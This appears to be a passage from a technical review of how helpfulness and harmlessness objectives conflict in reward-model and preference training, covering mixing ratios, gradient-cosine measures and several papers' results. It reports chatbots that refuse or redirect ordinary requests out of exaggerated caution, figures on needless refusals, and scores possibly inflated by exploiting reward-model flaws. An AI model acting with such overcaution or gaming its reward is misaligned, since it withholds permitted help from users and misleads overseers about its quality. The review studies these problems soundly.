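This design is a cleaner test than the mixing experiment because every model sees the same helpfulness pairs, so a shortage of them can't explain the loss. But the small model may still have learned less about helpfulness without learning anything that contradicts it. Many training algorithms keep the overall size of each update roughly constant, so a heavy weight on harmlessness leaves a smaller part of each update for helpfulness.

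Tanwar and Atanasova found that models trained on pooled data often did worse than those trained on a single objective. But their 54 models came from the small SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that interference is greatest in small models.

Accuracy also captures only part of the effect. Bai and colleagues compared the models' score gaps with how often the models were right. Helpfulness-only models were very well calibrated, while pooled models were slightly under-confident, with score gaps a little too small for their accuracy.

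### Adding summaries instead

Bai and colleagues ran a control with comparisons of article summaries to test whether any second dataset would cause the same interference. They rewrote the comparisons as conversations in which a user asks for a summary and the assistant provides one. They then trained separate reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, on the summaries, and on all the data together. Large models trained on all the data did as well on each test as models trained only on the data for that test.

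This rules out the most general explanations, that a single score can't serve two tasks or that a large model lacks the capacity for both. Bai and colleagues conclude that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is relatively unusual.

But unlike the harmlessness pairs, the summarisation pairs don't systematically reward answers that the helpfulness pairs penalise. Their prompts are also very easy to recognise, since each one opens with the same request, while a red-team prompt can look much like an innocent question. The control therefore doesn't establish whether the interference comes from opposite preferences or from prompts that are hard to tell apart. A harder control would add a task whose prompts resemble everyday requests but whose preferences don't oppose those in the helpfulness pairs.

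### Exaggerated caution in reinforcement learning

An imbalance between the objectives also appeared when Anthropic used its reward models to train chatbots. Early in the project, many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues compared the scores of the chatbot's answers with those of the answers in the comparison data. The chatbot's answers scored near the top of the data's range on red-team prompts, but within the usual range on helpfulness prompts. Training had optimized too much for harmlessness, while helpfulness could still improve.

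This is probably because harmlessness is easier to learn. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-team prompt, and the chatbot only has to recognise that the prompt is harmful. A good answer to an ordinary question takes much more skill. Collecting more harmlessness pairs of the same kind would not have helped, because such pairs contain few replies better than a refusal.

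The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This ratio differs from the one in the mixing experiment because it changes which prompts the chatbot trains on and leaves the reward model unchanged. While training a later chatbot, the team measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the better answer in held-out pairs. This did not improve on harmlessness pairs, and the team suspects that the large share of helpfulness prompts was responsible.

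### Training further on one objective

The alignment dimension conflict (ADC) measure from *Hummer* takes the idea of an uneven ratio to its limit, because each copy of the pooled model trains further on one objective alone. Write u(s) for the pooled model's accuracy on objective s, and u(i, s) for the accuracy after further training on objective i. With n objectives, the measure is

ADC = average over i of [ sum over s ≠ i of min(u(i, s) − u(s), 0)² / (n − 1) ]

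The minimum discards gains, so only losses count. Suppose extra helpfulness training lowers harmlessness accuracy by 12 points and extra harmlessness training lowers helpfulness accuracy by 5. The ADC is then the mean of the squared losses, (144 + 25) / 2 = 84.5, which is close to the value *Hummer* reports for HH-RLHF.

The square root of the ADC is easier to interpret, because it gives a typical loss in percentage points.

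| Dataset | Objectives | Pairs | ADC | Typical loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 170,000 | 85.04 | 9.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 64,000 | 67.23 | 8.2 |
| Hummer | 6 | 46,000 | 14.35 | 3.8 |
| Hummer, adaptive sampling | 6 | 46,000 | 11.04 | 3.3 |
| Hummer-F, adaptive sampling | 6 | 37,000 | 9.62 | 3.1 |

All the reward models started from Llama 2-7B. Hummer is a re-sorted version of UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests. Hummer-F leaves out the pairs with the smallest differences in quality. Adaptive sampling changes the ratio during training by drawing more pairs for objectives where the model's accuracy is below average.

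Squaring exaggerates the contrast between datasets. The ADC for HH-RLHF is almost nine times the lowest value, but the typical loss is only three times as large. Hummer's low values are also partly due to its design. GPT-4 proposed 37 qualities, then reduced them to six meant to conflict as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Harmlessness is not one of the six, so the dataset avoids its conflict with helpfulness without resolving it.

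A high ADC doesn't prove that labels conflict, either. Neural networks often lose old abilities when trained on something new, even if nothing in the new data contradicts the old. Random variation also raises the ADC, because the measure excludes gains. If the true effect were zero and the accuracies varied normally with a standard deviation of σ points, the ADC would average σ²/2. A standard deviation of 3 points would give 4.5, which is not negligible compared with Hummer's values but is far too small to explain 85.

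Further training on a second objective need not undo the first. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models carried out tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing disk space or updating a patient's medication. Safety here mostly meant taking care with legitimate requests, not refusing harmful ones. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training:

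persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

The result was 84%. The training method, DPO, probably contributed because it discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, which in the second stage was the safety-trained model.

The experiment used the same tasks and the same recorded attempts at them for both objectives. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated across those attempts (R² = 0.01), but when Plaut plotted the trained models, they fell along a line on which safer models were less helpful (R² = 0.77). Training on both objectives at once gave another point on that line, even though some attempts in the data scored well on both, for instance by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. Neither different prompts nor a general opposition between the scores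 can explain this trade-off. The models may mainly have learned to act more or less readily, which raises one score and lowers the other.

### Newer experiments with the ratio

Most recent experiments vary the ratio while training the chatbot itself, so they give only indirect evidence about reward models. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, on helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback and harmlessness pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, instruction following with IFEval and toxicity with Toxigen.

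| Training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.64% | 35.30% | 51.60% |
| Helpfulness only | 17.59% | 42.51% | 36.10% |
| Harmlessness only | 6.66% | 29.02% | 100.00% |
| Both, in proportion to dataset size | 6.90% | 41.22% | 99.99% |
| Both, sampled equally | 15.51% | 44.18% | 99.93% |
| Both, adaptive sampling | 16.88% | 44.55% | 99.99% |

When the datasets were weighted by size, the chatbot scored almost 11 points lower on AlpacaEval than the helpfulness-only model. Equal sampling reduced the gap to about 2 points and left the Toxigen score almost unchanged, so the proportions caused most of the apparent conflict. However, Toxigen is an easy test, since every model trained on harmlessness pairs scored near 100%, and none of the three tests directly measures needless refusals. In another experiment that also included coding, equal sampling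 gave a lower average score (44.96%) than weighting by size (50.95%), so it is not a general remedy.

The adaptive method compares the pooled model's loss on each pair with that of a model trained on only one dataset. Corrado and colleagues call the difference excess loss, and they set the ratio by sampling more from the dataset where it is largest. Excess loss is close to a direct measure of interference.

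Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, kept the general data at about 260,000 examples and added either 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples, so safety made up about 7% or 19% of the total. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B with DPO. On 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app, the share of safe answers from Llama3-8B rose from 53.8% before training to 70.9% with the smaller safety set and 77.6% with the larger. Its average on knowledge, reasoning and coding tests stayed at 67.3% with the smaller set but fell to 59.8% with the larger. The average for Qwen2-7B was 79.5% before training, 79.3% with the smaller set and 71.0% with the larger. The amount of general data didn't change, so a shortage of it can't explain these drops. But the tests don't measure helpfulness as annotators judge it, and the larger mixture also involved more training.

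Several other experiments suggest that no single ratio works everywhere. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which a chatbot learns to imitate example answers. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone, and within 10 to 30 steps all of them refused more than 80% of harmless prompts. Adding helpful examples made the models more selective, though the best mixture differed between models. With the selected mixtures, the models still refused 14.0 to 22.6% of harmless prompts.

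*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), about a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports an experiment that varied the share of general data from 10 to 60% of the training set. Safety held up to a share of 30% and weakened from 40%. Needless refusals declined until the share reached 50% but rose again at 60%, where safety was also weakened. An experiment with only two or three ratios could miss this rise.

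The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples while fine-tuning three open models on mathematics problems. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. When the safety examples came from BeaverTails, a larger share made the models less safe, possibly because the examples were noisy. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) varied the general data instead, and found that the dataset with the smallest loss of general ability also gave the smallest gain in safety.

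*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) kept 10,000 safety pairs fixed and added up to 5,000 synthetic pairs whose prompts combine several intentions. The helpfulness win rate rose to as much as 73%, while more than 97% of answers remained harmless. One would not predict this result from a ratio that counts all safety pairs as interchangeable.

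*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) gives some further support for the link with model size. It mixed in pairs that favour protecting private data. As the share of these pairs grew, harmlessness accuracy fell steadily in a model with 270 million parameters, but not in one with 2 billion. The two models also belonged to different generations, so size may not be the cause.

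### Why a ratio curve has several explanations

Replacing helpfulness pairs with harmlessness pairs changes the criterion, the prompts and the amount of data for each objective, and the effects of these changes are easy to confuse. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), for example, compared training sets with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data, which contained 60,000, 35,457 and 5,457 examples respectively. The 15% and 100% sets have about the same number of safety examples, but only the 15% set also has some 30,000 general ones. The 0% set has twice as many general examples as the 15% set. A difference between any two of the resulting models could come from the proportions or from the amounts.

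Tan and colleagues added data instead of replacing it, which removes the shortage but lengthens training. Reweighting the loss keeps the pairs the same but changes how strongly the model learns from each kind of pair. In HH-RLHF, neither approach separates the effect of the criterion from the effect of the prompts. Plaut kept the prompts the same, but studied agents instead of reward models and compared only a few training sequences.

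Comparing four reward models, each differing from the previous one in a single respect, would distinguish between the explanations. The comparison would use the same test of helpfulness on ordinary requests for all four.

| Training pairs | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| 42,000 ordinary requests, helpfulness labels | – |
| 21,000 ordinary requests, helpfulness labels | Less data |
| The same 21,000, plus 21,000 red-team prompts with helpfulness labels | Different prompts added |
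| The same 42,000 pairs, with harmlessness labels on the red-team prompts | Different criterion |

A drop between the last two models would be the clearest sign of interference from the harmlessness criterion itself, because both models train on pairs with the same text. PKU-SafeRLHF already has both labels for its pairs, so this comparison would need no new annotation.

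## Measuring conflict between gradients

The ratio experiments compare models after training, so they show how much one objective reduces accuracy on the other, but not how this happens. For a closer view, a researcher can compute one gradient from a batch of helpfulness pairs and another from a batch of harmlessness pairs at any training step. The researcher can then measure the angle between the two gradients, which is simple to calculate but easy to misread.

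### The gradient of one comparison

Write Δ for the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, and p = σ(Δ) for the predicted probability of the preferred answer. The loss on the pair is −log σ(Δ), and its slope with respect to Δ is −(1 − p). The loss therefore falls fastest when training changes the parameters in the direction

g = (1 − p) × [∇r(preferred) − ∇r(other)]

Here ∇r(A) lists how fast A's score rises as each parameter increases. (Textbooks give the gradient the opposite sign, as the direction in which the loss rises. Reversing both gradients leaves the angle between them unchanged.)

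The factor 1 − p is the pull described earlier, and it is always positive. The bracket sets the gradient's direction, and the label only determines which answer comes first in it. Reversing the label therefore reverses the gradient's direction, so the gradients from two labels on the same pair always have a cosine of 1 or −1.

Two different pairs can have any cosine. Write d₁ and d₂ for their brackets. The dot product of the two gradients is

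g₁ · g₂ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × (d₁ · d₂)

Both pulls are positive, so the sign depends only on d₁ · d₂. In a reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, ∇r(A) is the list of A's features, and d is the difference between the features of the two answers. Two comparisons reinforce each other when the winners differ from the losers in similar ways, for instance because both winners are more polite. They oppose each other when the winner has more of a feature than the loser in one comparison and less of it in the other. If the differences have no features in common, the cosine is zero.

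An objective's gradient is the average of g over many pairs, in which the pairs the model predicts worst have the largest pulls.

### The conflict test

The gradient cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A small step of size η along g₂ lowers the first objective's loss by about η(g₁ · g₂). If the dot product is negative, the loss rises instead. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) accordingly call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative, in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

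g₁′ = g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₂‖²] × g₂

The sign of the cosine shows whether a step along g₂ hurts the first objective, but the size of the damage also depends on the lengths:

damage to objective 1 / gain on objective 2 = −cos(g₁, g₂) × ‖g₁‖ / ‖g₂‖

If the gradients of the two objectives, g₁ and g₂, have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.1, a small step along g₂ lowers the first objective by a tenth of the amount it raises the second. If g₁ is ten times as long as g₂ and the cosine is the same, the step lowers the first objective by as much as it raises the second.

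Pooled training adds the two objectives' gradients, so a negative cosine between them does not necessarily make either loss rise. For a small enough step, an objective's loss rises only if its gradient is shorter than |cos| times the length of the other. At a cosine of −0.16, one gradient would have to be more than six times as long as the other. Otherwise the step lowers both losses.

### Compatible objectives with a negative cosine

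The two-feature refusal model from the section on pooled comparisons shows how little the sign proves. Its score is a × (refusal) + b × (refusal to a harmful prompt). In a helpfulness pair, a full answer with features (0, 0) beats a refusal of an ordinary request with features (1, 0), so the difference is (−1, 0). In a harmlessness pair, a refusal with features (1, 1) beats a full answer with features (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 1). The cosine is

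(−1 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (1 × √2) ≈ −0.71

This is a strong conflict by the usual test, but a = −2 and b = 4 rank both kinds of pairs correctly, and ordinary training on the pool finds such a solution. Starting from a = b = 0, both pulls are 0.5 and the two updates to a cancel, so the first step raises only b. The model then predicts the harmlessness pairs better, which weakens their pull. From the second step on, the helpfulness pairs pull harder on a, so a falls. Both losses can then keep falling while the cosine stays at −0.71, because training changes the lengths of these gradients but not their directions.

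The conflict disappears if we rewrite the same model with one weight for refusals of ordinary requests and another for refusals of harmful ones. The rewritten model can produce exactly the same scores as before, but the feature differences are now (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The cosine therefore depends on how a network's parameters are arranged as well as on what the two objectives require.

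Objectives that contradict each other completely can have a less negative gradient cosine than some compatible objectives. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with two prompts, where the two objectives have opposite labels on both. At the starting point, the gradients of the two losses are (1, −1.76) and (−1, 0.24). The cosine is −1 for each prompt alone, but −0.68 for the full gradients because the relative sizes of the two gradients differ between prompts.

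If neither gradient is zero, some small step will improve both objectives unless the cosine between the gradients is exactly −1. Optimisation researchers call a point with no such step Pareto-critical. The refusal model with its second feature removed has a cosine of −1, and its objectives have to share a single number. In a network with millions of parameters, a cosine of exactly −1 over a whole batch would be extremely unlikely.

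### Reward consistency

The single-pair cosine depends only on the labels, so a developer can look for conflict in the data before training. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) call a pair reward-consistent if its preferred answer scores higher than the other on every objective.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
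|---|---|---|
| No, with a full explanation of genetic risks and the law | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A short note on history and modern advice | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A one-line no | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The first answer scores higher than the second on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so this pair is consistent. The second answer scores higher than the third on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness, so this pair is inconsistent.

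Their lemma concerns two existing variants of DPO, called MODPO and SPO, that train a chatbot on one objective's pairs while taking account of a reward model for another. With weights w₁ and w₂ for the objectives, the loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ(gap₁ − (w₂/w₁) × gap₂)

Here gap₁ is the score gap implied by the chatbot's probabilities, and gap₂ is the gap that the second objective's reward model assigns. Training can't change gap₂, so gap₂ affects only the pull, not the gradient's direction. The pull changes from σ(−gap₁) to σ(−gap₁ + (w₂/w₁) × gap₂). With gap₁ at 0 and equal weights, the pull is 0.5 without the second objective, 0.73 if gap₂ is 1, and 0.27 if gap₂ is −1. The second objective therefore contributes +0.23 or −0.23 along the same line. By the lemma, this contribution opposes the first objective's gradient if and only if the pair is inconsistent.

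The result is correct except for exact ties, but its scope is narrow. Even on an inconsistent pair, the pull stays positive, so training still moves the chatbot towards the answer that the first objective favours, only less strongly. The lemma also compares gradients only within one pair, so it doesn't cover how training on that pair affects others. In the two-feature model, every helpfulness pair lowers a, which also lowers the scores of refusals of harmful prompts, whether or not the full answer in the helpfulness pair is also the more harmless one. The proof doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' claim that consistency ensures improvement across all objectives.

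They report that 60% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a later version of the HelpSteer dataset, fail the test on helpfulness and harmlessness combined. *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 40% of pairs fail on harmlessness alone. Both figures could be right, because a pair also fails the combined test when the helpfulness reward model disagrees with the human label. If that model agreed with 70% of the labels and the harmlessness model independently favoured the winner in 60% of pairs, 42% would pass and 58% would fail. HelpSteer2 consists of general requests, so most of the failures probably come from small differences between two harmless answers, and neither figure is a count of dangerous answers.

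#### Training on consistent and inconsistent pairs

To test the idea, Xu and colleagues first trained a Llama-3 chatbot for harmlessness with DPO, on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained it for helpfulness on a second dataset, using either all of its pairs, only the inconsistent ones, or only the consistent ones. The harmless rate is the share of replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that a safety classifier judges safe. The helpfulness win rate is how often GPT-4o prefers the trained chatbot's answers to those it gave before either stage of training.

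| Helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmlessness training only) | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

(The main text names UltraFeedback as the second dataset and an appendix names HelpSteer2. The figures for all pairs match the paper's later results for UltraFeedback.)

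Other things being equal, a smaller dataset does less damage, which could explain part of the result for consistent pairs. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the inconsistent pairs are also a subset and did more damage than the full dataset. The selection procedure helps explain the extra damage, because the harmlessness scores came from the harmlessness-trained chatbot itself. An inconsistent pair is therefore one where helpfulness training reverses a preference the chatbot had just learned.

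The consistent pairs kept the chatbot safe but captured only about a fifth of the gain in helpfulness. To get more, Xu and colleagues generated eight new answers per prompt, scored them on both objectives and chose the consistent pair with the largest helpfulness gap. On UltraFeedback prompts, this gave a harmless rate of 84.42% and a win rate of 71.13%. They also mixed in slightly inconsistent pairs. When these made up 10% of the data, the harmless rate was 82.11% and the win rate 73.04%. At 20%, the harmless rate fell to 75.00%, while the win rate rose only to 74.28%.

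Another experiment shows how much of the benefit came from the consistency rule. Training on both objectives at once with the original data gave a harmless rate of 56.15% and a win rate of 71.05%. Generating new answers and choosing the pair with the largest average gap, without requiring consistency, gave 94.03% and 70.06%. Adding the consistency requirement raised these to 96.34% and 77.01%. Most of the improvement in safety came from new answers scored on both objectives, while the consistency rule mainly improved helpfulness.

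### Combining opposing gradients

Other researchers change how training combines the gradients and leave the data alone. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve a chatbot's safety training when customers fine-tune the model on their own data. They apply PCGrad's projection only to the customer's gradient, removing any part that opposes the safety gradient and leaving the safety gradient intact.

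*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GAPO, a method that builds on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). MGDA takes a weighted average of the objectives' gradients, with weights chosen to make the average as short as possible. For small steps, every objective with a positive weight then improves at the same rate. But the shortest gradient has the most influence, and it often belongs to an objective that is already nearly optimal. Before averaging, GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, which is 1 or 2, so objectives with longer gradients improve faster.

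RACO, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from an average of the objectives' gradients, using weights the user chooses. It then adds a correction that favours the objective improving least. The correction's length is a fixed fraction c of the average gradient's length. In their experiments, the correction sometimes favoured an objective the user had given little weight, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for it.

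Applying each rule to the first step of the two-feature model shows how the rules differ. The helpfulness gap is the score of a full answer to an ordinary request minus the score of a refusal. The harmlessness gap is the score of a refusal to a harmful prompt minus the score of a full answer. The rules scale their updates differently, so only the signs and the proportions within a row are comparable.

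| Method | Update to (a, b) | Change in helpfulness gap | Change in harmlessness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |
| SafeGrad's projection, protecting harmlessness | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | +2 |
| PCGrad | (−0.5, 1.5) | +0.5 | +1 |
| MGDA | (−0.2, 0.4) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (−0.1, 0.3) | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| RACO, equal weights, c = 0.4 | (−0.2, 0.5) | +0.2 | +0.3 |

Here the one-sided projection makes helpfulness worse, although the plain sum would have left it unchanged. The projection removes the part of the helpfulness gradient that opposes the harmlessness gradient, but that part had been cancelling the harmlessness gradient's effect on a. The other four methods improve both gaps from the first step.

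Yi and colleagues lost little accuracy on the customer's task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, when they used the one-sided rule. When 25% of the customer's data was harmful, accuracy was 93.9% with SafeGrad and 94.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. The share of replies to harmful prompts that were unsafe was 4.2% with SafeGrad and 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. But SafeGrad also replaces the usual safety loss with one that keeps the chatbot's word probabilities close to those of the original, so the projection may explain only part of these results.

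GAPO's results are for Mistral-7B, trained by reinforcement learning with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, MGDA scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, while GAPO with p = 1 scored 7.48 and 7.92. Training on helpfulness alone gave 9.52 and −11.77. The same two models provided both the training signal and these scores, so the scores may partly reflect answers that exploit the models' flaws.

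Chen and colleagues trained four small chatbots on BeaverTails and had GPT-5.1 compare RACO, which handles the conflict explicitly, with plain weighting of the two losses. With equal weights, RACO won between 48.8% and 64.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, so it helped some models and made almost no difference to others.

The main results for GAPO and RACO don't include the cosine between helpfulness and harmlessness gradients. Both methods are designed for conflicting gradients, but a better final trade-off doesn't show how strongly the gradients opposed each other during training.

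### Measured cosines

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient of the customer's task and the gradient of safety training as they raised the share of harmful examples in the customer's data.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The steady fall suggests that the cosine responds to real opposition. But the customer's harmless data covered a narrow task, and the harmful data taught the chatbot to comply with dangerous requests, so the result does not measure helpfulness against harmlessness.

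The last column, which uses only harmful examples, is a useful reference point. One gradient trains the chatbot to comply with harmful requests and the other trains it to refuse them. These objectives seem about as opposed as two objectives can be, yet the cosine between the gradients is only −0.16. Judging that number on a scale from −1 to 1 would understate the opposition.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, directly measured conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, updating only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, with about 84 million parameters in total. Five to eight times during the second stage of each run, they compared the current gradient with the first objective's gradient on a fixed batch.

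Their accuracy measure is the share of held-out pairs on which training shifted the chatbot towards the preferred answer. A value of 50% means no overall shift. The last two rows cover instruction following and honesty in UltraFeedback, a comparison case where the objectives should support each other.

| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Mean cosine | Accuracy on the first objective, before and after the second stage |
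|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | −0.004 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | −0.007 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | −0.003 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | +0.028 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | +0.004 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | −0.001 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

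All the cosines are close to zero, although helpfulness accuracy fell by about ten points in two of the runs. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause of these drops. They suggest other causes, such as gradual drift or the absence of the first objective's data, and call their evidence suggestive.

The UltraFeedback rows give a reason to doubt even this cautious conclusion. Training on instruction following alone raised accuracy on honesty from 50% to 84.3%. During the honesty stage, the average margin on instruction-following pairs (how far training had shifted the chatbot towards the preferred answers) rose from 8.2 to 15.1. The two objectives clearly help each other, so a sensitive measurement should have given a clearly positive cosine, but the cosine was 0.004. If the method misses objectives that strongly help each other,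 it could also miss ones that strongly conflict.

The HH-RLHF figures support this. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, the average harmlessness margin rose by 0.971 and the helpfulness margin fell by 0.503, about half as much. With gradients of equal length, a cosine of −0.007 predicts damage of less than 1% of the gain. The formula applies to losses, not margins, and holds only for small steps, but those qualifications would have to account for a factor of about 70. Each objective also clearly damaged the other in the first stage, when nobody was measuring the cosine. Harmlessness training alone lowered helpfulness accuracy from 50% to 38.1%.

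The positive cosine of 0.028 on PKU-SafeRLHF came from a run in which helpfulness accuracy fell by 9.9 points while the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled. The margin must have risen a lot on some pairs and fallen a little on many others. A gradient averaged over pairs can reflect the large gains more than the small but more numerous losses.

### Why a cosine near zero is hard to interpret

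Noise may explain much of this. A batch contains a limited number of pairs, so its gradient is the true average plus a random error. When the two batches are independent, the errors mostly cancel out of the dot product, but they make both gradients longer, and the cosine divides by those lengths. If the error is k times as long as the true gradient in each batch, then

measured cosine ≈ true cosine / (1 + k²)

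With k = 3, a true cosine of −0.71 appears as −0.07. With k = 8, a true cosine of −0.5 appears as about −0.008, close to the value Bhandari and colleagues found on HH-RLHF. Chen and colleagues also note that gradient directions are noisy in models with so many parameters.

Comparing two separate batches of *helpfulness* pairs shows how much noise shrinks the cosine. Both batches have the same true gradient, so their cosine would be 1 without noise, but with k = 3 it is only 0.1. Dividing the measured cosine between the two objectives, −0.07, by 0.1 recovers the true value, about −0.7. Without this baseline, a cosine near zero could mean that the objectives are unrelated or that the batches are too small.

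Two random directions in a space of 84 million parameters typically have a cosine of about ±0.0001, so even −0.007 is much larger in magnitude than chance would suggest. The true threshold for significance is higher, because real gradients vary mainly along a small number of directions. A significance test based on the raw parameter count would therefore show "conflict" almost everywhere.

The cosine between the two gradients also depends on whether they come from the same pairs. If both labels apply to the same batch, each pair contributes equally to the gradient, and the pairs' feature differences are unrelated, the cosine is the share of pairs on which the labels agree minus the share on which they disagree. For PKU-SafeRLHF, where human labels disagree on 53.83% of pairs, that gives −0.08. For labels from the reward models in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, which order only 26% of pairs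 the same way, it gives −0.48. With a different batch for each label, the same assumptions give a cosine of zero, because no pair appears in both.

A single cosine for the whole network can hide conflicts in parts of it. For example, if two layers have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 and all their gradients are equally long, their combined cosine is 0. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore measures conflict separately for each attention head, a component that passes information between words. It scores conflict as (1 − cos)/2, which is 0 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for unrelated gradients and 1 for opposite ones. The safety gradients come only from harmful prompts and the utility gradients from general benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect the difference in prompts. GAPO computes gradients from only the last layer to save memory, so conflicts in earlier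 layers don't affect how it combines the objectives.

Gradients shrink as a model fits its data, so noise makes up a larger share of gradients measured late in training. In the two-feature model with judges who follow the 88% probabilities, both average gradients are zero at a = −2 and b = 4, so any cosine measured there comes entirely from the random choice of pairs. Measuring early in training reduces this problem, but the model may not yet have learned to distinguish ordinary requests from dangerous ones. The training step can also differ in direction from the gradient, because Adam, the optimiser Xu and colleagues used, rescales the update to each parameter.

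**Chatbots and reward models.** All the measured cosines above come from chatbots. A reward model gives one score to the whole answer. DPO replaces that score with the chatbot's log-probability of the answer, which is a sum over all its words, so long answers can produce large gradients for reasons unrelated to either objective.

Gradients from reinforcement learning give less direct evidence of interference between objectives learned from comparisons. In GAPO, the reward and cost models stay fixed, and the gradients describe how to change a chatbot so that its own answers score better. When these gradients oppose each other, the two scores favour different changes to the chatbot. This can't show that training on one kind of comparison made a reward model worse at judging the other, because Dai and colleagues had trained the two models separately.

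## Neurons shared by the two objectives

Gradients describe a single step of training, but researchers can also examine a finished reward model and look for the parts each objective depends on. Tanwar and Atanasova did this with their 54 models and concluded that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons. Their tests of the models' behaviour give good evidence of interference, at least in small models, but the evidence that shared neurons cause it is much weaker.

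### The 54 models

The six backbones, the pretrained language models that the reward models started from, were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and three sizes of the newer SmolLM2. The three random seeds changed details such as the order of the data. Tanwar and Atanasova trained all parameters for two passes through the data and kept the version of each model with the best accuracy on held-out pairs.

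The pooled models trained on all of the roughly 161,000 pairs, so they had as many pairs of each kind as the single-objective models. A shortage of data therefore can't explain their lower accuracy, although it could partly explain the lower accuracy in Anthropic's mixing experiment.

| Backbone | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Pooled model | Pooled minus the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
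| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | −6.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | −4.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | −1.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | −4.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | −3.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | −5.9 |

Each accuracy is for held-out pairs of the kind the model trained on. In the SmolLM2 family, the accuracy lost from pooling shrinks steadily with model size, as Bai and colleagues' results would suggest. The GPT-2 family has no such trend, and its largest model loses the most accuracy. However, the pooled GPT-2 Large models varied far more between seeds than any others, so their accuracy is the least reliable figure in the table.

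### Losses and gains on outside tests

Tanwar and Atanasova then tested the models on three public benchmarks for reward models. In RewardBench, the model picks the better of two answers, while in RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench it picks the best of several. The researchers classified 17 of the 25 subtests, covering chat, reasoning and instruction following, as helpfulness and the other eight as harmlessness.

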